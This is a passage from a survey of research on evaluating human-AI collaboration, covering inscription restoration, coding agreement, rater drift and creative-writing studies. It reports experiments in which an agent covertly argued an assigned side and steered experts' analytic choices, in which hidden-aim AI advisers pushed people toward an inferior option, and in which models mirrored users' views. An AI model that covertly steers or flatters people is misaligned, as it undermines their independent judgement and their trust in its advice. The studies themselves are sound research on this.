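Without any structure, the team of three did worse than the agent alone. A possible reason appears in the logs of one session, where both simulated humans contributed but nobody had the job of checking the agent's method, and a wrong criterion went into the final answer. With both forms of structure, the team did about the same amount of work but scored 0.13 higher than it did without structure. Its lead over the agent alone was 0.05, about the size of the standard error of each score, so Kotalwar and colleagues have not shown that the team was better than the agent.

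The process scores help find where a team went wrong, but they can't replace the outcome score. The agent alone had the best-supported answers but the second-best performance. In teams with just the simulated interpreter, the shared record raised initiative from 0.37 to 0.69 while performance fell from 0.68 to 0.64.

The approval steps most need testing with real people, because a simulated colleague reads every request, while a busy person may approve the tenth one without looking.

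## Interpreting texts and data with an AI

Interpreting evidence means deciding what it shows, and often more than one answer is defensible. For example, a historian works out when an undated stone was carved, a sociologist decides whether an interview passage expresses distrust, and an analyst judges whether farm records show that an advisory programme worked.

Almost every measure described so far depends on knowing who was right. If a sociologist changes a label from "distrust" to "fatigue" after reading an AI's suggestion, an experimenter can record the change but can't look up whether the new label is better. Researchers have instead hidden an answer they already know, measured how much readers agree, or assigned the AI's preference at random to see whether people's conclusions follow it.

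### Inscriptions with a hidden answer

Researchers can test the restoration of ancient inscriptions by hiding some legible letters, asking for the missing text and comparing the answer with the original letters. Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues did this in *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (2022) with Ithaca, a system they had trained on ancient Greek inscriptions.

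| Condition | Gaps restored correctly |
|---|---|
| Historians alone | 25% |
| Ithaca alone | 62% |
| Historians with Ithaca | 72% |

Historians working with Ithaca scored ten points higher than Ithaca alone, even though Ithaca was far better at the task than the historians were. In the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger partner.

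The format of Ithaca's output probably helped. Ithaca listed 20 possible restorations with a probability for each, and the right one was on the list about 78% of the time. Historians could therefore look for the candidate that suited the grammar and the occasion, which is easier than composing the missing words. A historian who relied only on the list and always recognised the right candidate would have scored about 78%.

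The successor system, Aeneas, works mainly on Latin inscriptions and also retrieves similar texts, which historians call parallels. In *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (2025), Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues tested it with 23 historians, who found the parallels a useful starting point for research in 90% of cases. Historians using Aeneas did better than either historians or Aeneas alone at restoring texts and naming the Roman province an inscription came from. The paper does not report the same advantage for dating, where Aeneas alone came within about 13 years of the accepted date range on average.

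These are good results, but covering up letters turns interpretation back into a question with a right answer. The experimenter also knows how many letters are covered, whereas the length of a real gap may be unknown. The right text was among Aeneas's top 20 suggestions in 73% of cases when it was given the length of the gap, and in 58% when it was not.

When an AI is tested on dating texts, the hidden answer used to score it is often an earlier scholar's interpretation. Historians long dated a group of Athenian decrees to before 446 BC, partly because of the shape of one letter, but more recent work dates many of them to the 420s. Ithaca's average date for the group was 421 BC. An evaluator who used the older dates as ground truth would have marked this as an error, even though it agrees with the newer scholarship.

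An AI system's output can also reflect such a dispute. Scholars disagree about when the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements was composed. Aeneas gave a spread of dates with two peaks, a smaller one in the last decade BC and a larger one between AD 10 and 20, close to the two main positions. A score that rewards only the single nearest date would give no credit for reflecting both positions.

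### Agreement between coders

Most interpretive work has no answer key, so researchers measure agreement instead. In qualitative coding, a researcher reads interviews or other texts and attaches labels, called codes, to passages. A second coder labels the same texts, and the two compare results. Many researchers now use a language model as the second coder, or have it code everything and then check its work.

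Suppose a person and an AI each read 100 interview passages and decide whether to apply the code "distrust of doctors":

| | AI applies the code | AI does not |
|---|---|---|
| Person applies the code | 20 | 10 |
| Person does not | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 passages, but some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both leave most passages uncoded. Cohen's kappa, named after the American psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

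κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person and the AI each apply the code to 30% of passages. If they did so independently of each other and of the text, both would apply it to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of passages and neither would apply it to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58, and:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.52 is "moderate". The same raw agreement can produce very different kappas. If both had applied a rarer code to 5 passages and neither had applied it to 75, with the 20 disputed passages again split evenly, they would still agree on 80 passages, but kappa would be only 0.22.

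Kappa is informative only if the two coders worked separately. Suppose the person sees the AI's codes first and adopts them on 16 of the 20 passages they would have disputed (eight in each direction). They now agree on 96 passages, chance agreement is still 0.58, and kappa rises from 0.52 to 0.90. It would rise by the same amount whether the AI had noticed something the person missed or had misread all 16 passages. Adding a second human coder doesn't help if that coder has also seen the AI's codes, since the two people will then agree with each other by adopting those codes.

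*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how a language model's suggestions affect the way people label texts that have more than one plausible label. In the experiment, 410 online workers produced more than 7,000 labels. Some worked unaided, while others saw the model's suggestions in one of three formats. The suggestions did not make workers faster, but workers adopted them often enough to shift the overall distribution of labels. The same model also scored significantly higher when the researchers judged it against the assisted labels instead of the unaided ones.

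The workers were not trained qualitative researchers, who might defend their own readings more firmly. The circularity would still affect any team that lets coders review an AI's labels and then reports how well the AI agrees with the coders. A team can avoid this by having people code a random sample before they see the AI's output, calculating kappa on that sample alone, and using the assisted codes only for the rest.

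Agreement can also arise because the AI adapts to the user. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes perspective mirroring, in which a system adopts the user's way of interpreting things and plays down awkward evidence. It cites a study of 38 people's conversations with language models over two weeks. The models often agreed with a user more when they had information about that user. Condensed user profiles produced the largest increases in three of the five models, while one model showed no significant change. A coding assistant with access to a researcher's notes and earlier codes is therefore not an independent second reader, even if the researcher never sees its codes before assigning their own.

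Adding more AI judges doesn't make their agreement stronger evidence if they share the same preferences. In *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, researchers had a language model analyse collections of documents on machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy, 758 in all. One version of the analysis followed structured steps, such as looking for hidden assumptions and omissions. Judges based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored it 15.6% to 32.0% higher than a simple one-step analysis, and judges based on two other companies' models also preferred it. Four human experts, who didn't know which version they were reading, were split. Four people are too few to show which version is better, but the AI judges' agreement doesn't settle the question either.

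### When the same expert rates twice

An expert may disagree with their own earlier judgement. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but participants didn't know it would return.

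The average rating of the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 1.01. In an earlier version of the study, with 57 researchers, the rise was 0.61 points. With the larger sample, the interval includes zero, so it is uncertain whether scientists as a group became more generous.

Individual scientists were clearly inconsistent between their first and second ratings. The intraclass correlation was 0.59, where 1 means everyone repeated their first rating exactly and a value near 0 means the two ratings were unrelated. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points, nearly half the scale, before anyone could be confident that the person's opinion had really changed. For the separate criteria, they measured agreement between a scientist's two ratings using a version of kappa that gives partial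 credit for near misses. Agreement was 0.60 for originality but only 0.28 for clarity.

The scientists' priorities seemed steadier than their scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each criterion contributed to the overall rating and found no significant change between rounds. The order of the ideas, the time of day and the number of days between rounds didn't explain the inconsistent scores either.

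Shifts in how people rate the same idea matter when tuning an AI system to human ratings. After the first round, the researchers adjusted an AI evaluator to match the scientists' scores and had it choose six ideas for each scientist from the same pool of 100 as before. The new selections scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but this isn't clear evidence of improvement, because the score for the unchanged idea rose by 0.44 over the same period. After subtracting each scientist's change on that idea, the difference was −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

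Zhang and colleagues conclude that the apparent improvement disappeared. It would be more cautious to call the result inconclusive, because the interval also includes the full 0.29. The correction uses one repeated idea per person, and a single rating is noisy. On average, nearly half of the ideas chosen in the second round had also appeared in the first, which left the evaluator less room to show an improvement. Still, a study that compared only the raw scores would have reported an unsupported gain.

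The same problem can affect comparisons between people working alone and people working with an AI. If raters judge the unaided interpretations in March and the assisted ones in April, a shift in their standards will look like an effect of the AI. Mixing both kinds of interpretation in one session prevents this, and repeating a few items lets researchers measure how consistent the raters are.

### Giving the agent a side at random

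Agreement and expert ratings both substitute for a right answer. Researchers can avoid needing one by randomly assigning which of two reasonable options an AI favours. If people's choices follow the assignment, then the AI influenced them, whichever option is better. This test measures deference, which means adopting the AI's preferred option whether or not a right answer exists.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies whether one thing caused another. The three researchers worked on it at Anthropic or through its fellowship programme. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the trial was meant to test the common assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

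Participants played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service for its members. They had about an hour to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate the service's effect from synthetic farm records. They then advised the board whether to offer the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

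The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they reached the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | crop yield per hectare | crop yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | how enrolled farms changed relative to others | how farms' results differ after statistical adjustment |
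| Farms covered | enrolled farms | the whole membership |
| Weighting | every farm counts equally | bigger producers count more |
| Recommendation | roll out | discontinue |

Each of the four analytical choices had two defensible options, and picking one over the other could change the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

A separate coin flip for each participant and decision determined which option the agent would favour. Participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its side, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

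### How far the analysts followed

On the four analytical choices, participants took the agent's side 86% of the time. Without any influence, the figure would have been 50%, since a coin flip matches anyone's choice half the time. The effect is therefore smaller than 86% suggests, though still very large. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants chose an option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent opposed it.

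The two figures are consistent. If the analyst adopts whatever the agent favours on 72% of choices, and the agent makes no difference on the other 28%, half of that 28% will still match the agent by chance, giving 72% + 14% = 86%. If nobody reacted against the agent's advice, about seven in ten choices would have gone the other way had the coin landed differently.

The trial had four registered outcomes:

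| Outcome | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Option chosen on the four analytical choices | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommendation that conflicts with the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Switching after taking a side | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The agent's stated preference had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, and that effect could be due to chance. But the agent could plausibly have influenced the recommendation indirectly, through the four earlier choices, because the estimate each analyst had to compare with the board's threshold depended on them. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned for those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right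 61% of the time. The 82% is imprecise because it is based on at most 50 recommendations.

Much of the deference occurred before the analyst had formed a view. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, the agent stated its position first on 77% of decisions. On 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. KIberblick compares this with anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974.

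Analysts who had already taken a side were only slightly harder to sway. They changed sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, and the 53-point effect implies that they did so about 7% of the time when it agreed. In contrast, the clinicians in the seven diagnostic studies described earlier usually kept their own answer, doing so in 47% to 87% of disagreements. The analysts may have given way more easily because they could see that the agent's option was also reasonable, whereas a diagnosis can turn out to be wrong. The agent could also present arguments in conversation, while most of the clinicians saw only the AI's answer.

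IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. A sample of 50 is too small to rule out moderate differences between groups, so the result doesn't show that experts and beginners are equally easy to steer.

### What the analysts gave as their reasons

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of them guessed that its preferences had been assigned. Participants who had followed the agent on every choice were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

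These answers don't prove that the analysts were unaware of the influence. Someone who asks an analyst to justify a method wants to know why it suits the problem, and "the agent suggested it" doesn't explain that, so analysts could know about the influence and not mention it. Some might also have used the same arguments without any agent, because there are few good reasons to prefer yield per hectare. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along.

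The answers show that a written justification doesn't reliably reveal where a decision came from. A manager who read these reports would have found sound reasons and, in most cases, no sign that an agent had supplied them. People can also sincerely deny an influence that an experiment reveals. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents anchored on those prices as heavily as students did. The students admitted it, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

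### The analysts who worked without an agent

The agent also seems to have improved the parts of the work that can be checked for correctness. Of the 61 professionals recruited, 11 chose not to use AI, according to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The analysts who worked without AI also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

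Those figures correspond to about six flawed analyses out of 11 and three out of 50. The analysts chose whether to use the agent, so those who declined it may have differed in skill or in how they worked. The comparison is therefore only suggestive evidence of augmentation.

A smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), found a less favourable pattern among 20 professionals who thought aloud while using one agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Participants with more expertise tended to break the task into parts and inspect the agent's output, and they finished less of the test as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more and made more errors for reasons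 other than delegation.

Both studies are consistent with an agent that writes sound code for a well-defined analysis but is less reliable on an open-ended one. Counting errors would not have revealed the 72-point effect, because none of the options was an error.

### Limits of the trial

The most important limit is that the researchers instructed the agent to argue for a side. An ordinary agent might present the alternatives more evenly, so 86% may overstate deference in normal work. But ordinary agents are not neutral either. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. This shows a consistent default, but not how hard the agent would argue for it.

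The trial also used one task, one agent and artificial data. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and according to KIberblick, nearly a third had at most two years' experience of data analysis. An agronomist with firm views on crop yields might have been harder to influence. Lasser (2026), a researcher at the University of Graz, adds in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that the task had low stakes and was fairly value-neutral. Lasser expects people to be harder to influence when a decision matters to them or when the AI's bias conflicts with their own.

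The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration prevents researchers from seeing the data and then choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The delay hardly weakens the main finding, because the effect is very large and comes from a simple comparison of randomised groups. It gives more reason for caution about the recommendation, because a slightly different analysis could have moved the p-value from 0.069 to below the usual threshold of 0.05.

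### Is deference an error?

The analysts' deference was not overreliance, because both options were defensible. If an analyst has no strong view about weighting and accepts a good argument for counting every farm equally, they have arguably done nothing wrong. People adopt colleagues' suggestions in the same way, and the time this saves can go into checking the code.

This defence works best for a single decision that nobody cares much about. It is weaker when the options measure different things. Yield per hectare measures how well a farm uses its land, while yield per unit of cost measures how well it uses its money. The right choice depends on what the board wants, and the analyst could have asked. An analyst who accepts the agent's preference may make a value judgement on the client's behalf without noticing. The client takes the analyst's signature as evidence of independent judgement.

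The defence also assumes that the agent's preference is harmless. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which AI advisers with a hidden aim moved people's preferences towards an inferior option by up to 38 percentage points. Most participants still called the advisers helpful. People who can't tell when an agent is steering them between two good options may not notice when one of the options is bad.

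A further problem arises only when many people use the same agent, because readers can mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. Suppose that unaided analysts would split evenly on every choice. Two of them work separately with agents that have the same preferences, and each analyst follows the agent 86% of the time. They will agree on 0.86² + 0.14² = 76% of choices. If the two options are equally common overall, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.52, the same as for the interview coders. They will make all four choices identically 33% of the time, compared with 6% for unaided analysts. The extra agreement comes entirely from the agents' shared preferences. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such false consensus, and Lasser fears a "monoculture" of decisions that could fail all at once.

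How serious this is depends on whether agents keep their defaults or adopt their users' views, and the evidence is mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reuses a project in which many research teams analysed the same data on immigration. The human researchers' estimates varied with their attitudes to immigration. When two AI agents were given instructions expressing an anti-immigration view, their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

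*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) found the opposite on a health question. The share of runs in which an agent reached a given conclusion differed by 88 percentage points between task framings that fitted prior expectations and those that went against them. The gap fell to 72 points when the instructions specified which effect to estimate, and to 54 when they also identified the variables that came after the exposure, which an analyst might wrongly adjust for. The smaller gaps suggest that a precise question makes an agent less likely to follow its users' opinions and return their expectations as findings. A precise question should also limit the opposite problem, in which agents that ignore their users' opinions make different teams' results alike, because it leaves the agent fewer choices to make.

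Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents give the strongest case for each option or ask for the analyst's view first, but the trial tested neither approach. Asking first has a drawback in medicine, where clinicians who had committed to an answer then rejected good advice. This matters less when both options are sound, because sticking with either one doesn't reduce accuracy. But analysts who had already taken a side still abandoned it 60% of the time, so asking first may not be enough.

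Turner, a data analyst, wants to be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. Agents make the second part much faster. With four choices and two options for each, there are 16 possible analyses, and an agent can run them all in the time an analyst once needed for one. If 15 of the 16 put the farm programme above the board's threshold, the agent's choice of options hardly matters. If only eight do, the board has to decide what it means by productivity before anyone can advise it.

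## Creating with an AI

A short story cannot be wrong in the way an interpretation of an interview can, so experimenters evaluate creative work by asking people to rate it. They also compare the works with one another, because a tool that helps every writer may also make their stories more alike.

### Rating a single work

Psychologists usually score creativity on novelty, meaning how far a work departs from what people expect, and usefulness, meaning how well it serves its purpose. A plan to save water by banning baths might score high on novelty and low on usefulness. Researchers have to decide what usefulness means for fiction, and some ask whether a publisher could develop the story into a book.

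The standard procedure is the consensual assessment technique, in which several judges score each work independently, ideally without knowing whether it came from a person, an AI or both. In the 28 studies reviewed in *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), the judges included experts, ordinary readers and AI systems, and some participants rated themselves.

Judges who see one work at a time can't notice that many others resemble it. In an example from *Echoes in AI* (2025), GPT-4 repeatedly continues a Kafka short story from its opening. Each continuation is new text, but human readers find them conventional and much alike, and find Kafka's own ending unusual.

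### Diversity across a set

To measure how much a set of stories varies, researchers usually have a language model convert each story into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Stories with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. The distance between two stories is then 1 minus their similarity, and:

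diversity = sum of the distances between all pairs / number of pairs

Suppose three people each write a story about the sea. Alone, they write about a mutiny, a lonely lighthouse keeper and a talking whale. With an AI, all three start from its suggestion of a hidden treasure map, and their plots become tidier. In this invented example, the results are:

| | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the three stories | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 |
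| Average rating | 5 | 6 |
| Distances between the three pairs | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
| Diversity | 0.6 | 0.3 |

All three stories have improved, so someone who reads only one is better off, but a reader of all three will find the same map in each.

Diversity is useful only alongside quality ratings of the individual works, because a set of unrelated, nonsensical texts would also score very high.

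### The short-story experiment

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, were the first to demonstrate this pattern clearly. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to work alone, with the option of one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, or with the option of up to five. Writers couldn't change the prompt, reply to the model or paste its text into their story.

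Another 600 people rated about six stories each on nine-point scales, without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers who could request one AI idea scored 5.4% higher on novelty and 3.7% higher on usefulness than stories by unaided writers. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%, or about 0.3 and 0.45 points. Writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between conditions, so self-ratings alone would not have revealed the effect.

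The gains went mainly to people who had done badly on an earlier test, which asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. With five ideas available, the novelty of their stories rose by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%. This brought them level with the top scorers, who gained almost nothing.

The assisted stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its condition, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are roughly a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories. The assisted stories were closer to the AI's suggestions, which probably explains why they were more alike.

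Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer has a reason to use the AI, but if everyone does, readers have a narrower choice of stories.

### How far the pattern holds

Later reviews confirm both parts of the finding but report different effect sizes. Holzner and colleagues found that people's work was more creative with AI than without it (g = 0.27, 95% interval 0.02 to 0.53). The benefit was clear for laypeople (0.65) and absent for participants from universities and business. It was larger for product ideas (0.74) and close to zero for creative writing (0.05, −0.41 to 0.51), the task Doshi and Hauser used.

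Diversity fell by much more (g = −0.86, −1.33 to −0.40), but that estimate rests on six comparisons from four studies. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a small loss of diversity across 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. The conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports the loss as d = 0.33 (d is nearly the same measure as g). This estimate is better because it draws on far more evidence. The loss was larger when the task confined people to a narrow range of meanings than in open tests of divergent thinking, which ask for many varied answers.

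The loss of diversity can be much larger when the AI works alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 or GPT-4 in five datasets, and the AI's ideas were less diverse in all of them. The effect sizes ranged from 0.38 to 5.54, too widely for an average to be very informative. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added about two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. These figures probably overstate the effect of AI assistance, because people who take a model's suggestions still add something of their own.

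Part of the loss of diversity may come from giving everyone the same AI with the same instructions. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, GPT-4 received an identical prompt each time someone requested a sea story. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* (2026) extended the experiment with 300 plots that an AI had written as ten different personas. The stories by people who saw these plots were about as diverse as those by people who saw none.

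How groups rank also depends on when they are measured. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI systems or both wrote stories over repeated rounds. At first, the AI-only networks produced the most creative and most diverse stories. Their stories then became less diverse, while the mixed networks' stories went from about as diverse as the human-only networks' to the most diverse of all.

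Field evidence also limits the claim that AI narrows creative work. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that, after the release of the open-source system Stable Diffusion, artists who adopted text-to-image systems contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't. The artists chose whether to adopt these systems, so the more inventive ones may have been more likely to do so. The result is also compatible with a fall in average distance, because a collection can gain new ideas while its typical work becomes more ordinary.

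### Where the person joins in

*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) criticises earlier studies for testing only a few fixed arrangements of AI systems, tasks and users. In most of them, the person wrote and the AI made suggestions.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) varied the person's role instead. It divided story writing into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with each contributor in a chain working from the previous one's output. Some chains were all people and others were all AI agents. In the rest, people took one role (planning, drafting, reviewing or revising) and AI agents took the others. The 333 participants and the agents produced 427 stories, counting drafts and revisions, and independent non-expert readers rated them.

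The all-AI chains produced more creative but less diverse stories than the all-human chains. When a person wrote the plan, the stories were as creative as the all-AI ones and more diverse, and the extra diversity remained after all the later AI stages. Human revision also raised diversity but lowered creativity. Human drafting and reviewing affected diversity much less.

How people and AI agents edited the stories suggests why. People often removed or transformed parts of a story, while AI agents tended to keep what was there and elaborate on it, so an unusual plan could remain intact after an AI's edits. Each arrangement had only 21 to 24 complete chains, so the ranking of the four human roles needs to be replicated.

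### Pairs of AI agents

An experiment published in August 2026 asked whether the exchange of ideas needs a person at all. Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks*, set two business problems, about cafeteria food and disruptive staff parties, and one social problem, how society could save water. Four kinds of contributor wrote solutions of 50 to 100 words:

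- **AI pair with different roles:** one GPT-4 agent proposed a solution, and another criticised it and scored it out of ten. They repeated this until the score was ten.
- **AI pair with the same role:** two GPT-4 agents took turns criticising and revising until one of them gave a ten.
- **Single AI:** GPT-4 answered once.
- **Human pair:** two people worked together in an online chatroom. The researchers recruited 102 such pairs through a UK university in December 2023.

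Each condition had 100 or 102 solutions to each problem, for a total of 1,212. Three trained judges rated them independently and later met to settle extreme disagreements.

Both kinds of AI pair beat the human pairs on creativity and novelty in all three tasks. They also beat the single AI on novelty in all three tasks and on creativity in two. The single AI was more creative than the human pairs in the first two tasks, but not in the third, which was about saving water. The AI pairs with different roles gave the most useful answers in the water task.

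Luan and colleagues report F statistics, which compare the variation between conditions with the variation within them. These can be converted into the share of all variation in the ratings that the four conditions account for:

share = 3F / (3F + 398)

(For creativity in the water task, the last number is 397.) By convention, a share of 14% counts as large.

| Problem | Creativity | Novelty | Usefulness |
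|---|---|---|---|
| First business problem | 29% | 53% | 4% |
| Second business problem | 20% | 41% | 2% |
| Saving water | 39% | 41% | 17% |

The differences in creativity and novelty are therefore large, but each share covers all four conditions together, so it doesn't show how far the AI pairs were ahead of the single AI.

Luan and colleagues credit the exchange between agents, but the AI pairs had about four exchanges per problem, while the single AI had only one attempt. A single agent that revised its own answer four times might have done just as well. The human baseline was also weak, because people often produce fewer good ideas in groups than they would working separately, and the experiment did not test individuals working alone.

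It also had no pairs of one person and one AI, so it can't show whether a person would have made the agents' work better or worse. It didn't measure diversity either, so a hundred solutions from one model could all be highly rated and nearly identical.

### What the AI could have done alone

Most creative studies test whether a tool helps people by comparing people who have it with people who don't. De Rooij and Biskjaer required only that comparison, according to PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies, used the same comparison. Of the studies Holzner and colleagues list, 12 measured how creative people were with AI, and only five of those also contributed a score for the AI alone.

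An AI-alone condition is also harder to define for a story than for a diagnosis. If a researcher has a model write twenty stories and submits the best one, the researcher has made an important creative choice. A fair baseline needs a fixed prompt and a rule for choosing the output.

Without an AI-only baseline, an improvement over the person working alone is easy to mistake for synergy. Readers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment preferred the assisted stories, but they never rated a story written entirely by GPT-4. Such stories might have been rated higher or lower than those from both groups of writers.

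On average, AI systems and people seem to perform similarly when working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found this for creation tasks in their 2026 analysis. *Generative AI has not yet surpassed humans in creative idea generation* reached the same conclusion from 17 studies, and Holzner and colleagues estimated the difference at −0.05 (−0.26 to 0.16). If only these averages mattered, the gain of 0.27 for assisted people would put them ahead of both people and AI systems working alone.

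But Holzner and colleagues found signs that studies favourable to AI were missing from the published record. Correcting for this changed the estimate from −0.05 to 0.36 in the AI's favour, which would leave assisted people no better than the AI alone. These figures come from different sets of studies, so the comparison is rough. Holzner and colleagues also cite recent direct comparisons, which are more reliable and found no significant gain from adding human input to AI-generated content.

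The writing chains show how an AI-alone score can change the case for keeping a person involved. Human planning followed by AI writing looks like a large gain in creativity over the all-human chains, but the stories were no more creative than those from the all-AI chains, only more varied. A publisher who wants one good story might leave the person out, while one who wants fifty different stories has a reason to hire planners.

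### Recording how the work was made

The writing chains had fixed roles, so Li and colleagues knew who had done what. When roles aren't fixed, researchers have to work this out from a log. A person or a program labels each action in the log, for example as proposing an idea, revising one or choosing among several.

*Interaction-Centered Intelligence* (Davis, 2026) describes one such system, the AI Drawing Partner, in which a person and a program take turns adding lines to a picture. In one 108-second session, the person took six turns, introduced one new idea and elaborated on existing ones three times. The program took seven turns, introduced two ideas and elaborated four times. The system also counts accepted and rejected ideas and plots interaction curves of measures such as each partner's share of the work over the session. A curve could show that the person had gradually stopped contributing,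 which would not be visible in the finished drawing.

Other process measures rely on what participants report. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025) covers user studies of 62 systems for art, music, writing and similar work. In 28 systems, people could not alter or remove the AI's contribution. In 16 they had limited control, such as choosing between options the AI had set, and in 18 they had full control. People with more control tended to report more satisfaction, more trust and a stronger sense that the work was theirs. But the systems differed in many other ways, so control may not be the only cause.

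Readers may want the credit for an AI-assisted story to be shared even when its writer feels like the sole author. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, readers rated the stories and then learned which writers had received AI ideas. They rated those writers' claim to ownership at least 25% lower than that of unaided writers, although most still considered the use of AI ethical and the writing a creative act.

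Research on interactive systems tends to focus on people's experience. *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* (Zhang, Wang and Yi, 2025) reviewed 134 papers from leading conferences in the field. Of these, 62 used qualitative research, 61 used user-centred design and 49 used mixed methods, with some papers in more than one group. Fifty-nine papers used interviews. These methods can explain why a songwriter rejected a melody, but they are poorly suited to measuring whether working with the AI improved the song.

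### Whether the interaction deserves a score

Davis argues that researchers should mainly evaluate the interaction between the person and the AI. In a joint drawing, each partner responds to what the other just did, so an idea may belong to neither of them alone. The finished picture doesn't record how the partners adapted to each other or recovered from a misunderstanding. Davis would therefore assess how well the partners coordinate, how evenly they take part and whether the collaboration stays coherent over time.

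A rich exchange can still produce a poor picture. Davis hypothesizes that interaction measures will predict creative success beyond what product ratings explain, but leaves this for others to test. Existing evidence gives little reason to assume it. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, writers improved their stories with a few clicks and no conversation. The human pairs studied by Luan and colleagues apparently exchanged more messages per problem than the AI pairs, but their solutions were rated less creative. In the simulated archaeology teams described earlier, one change made members share the initiative more evenly while performance fell.

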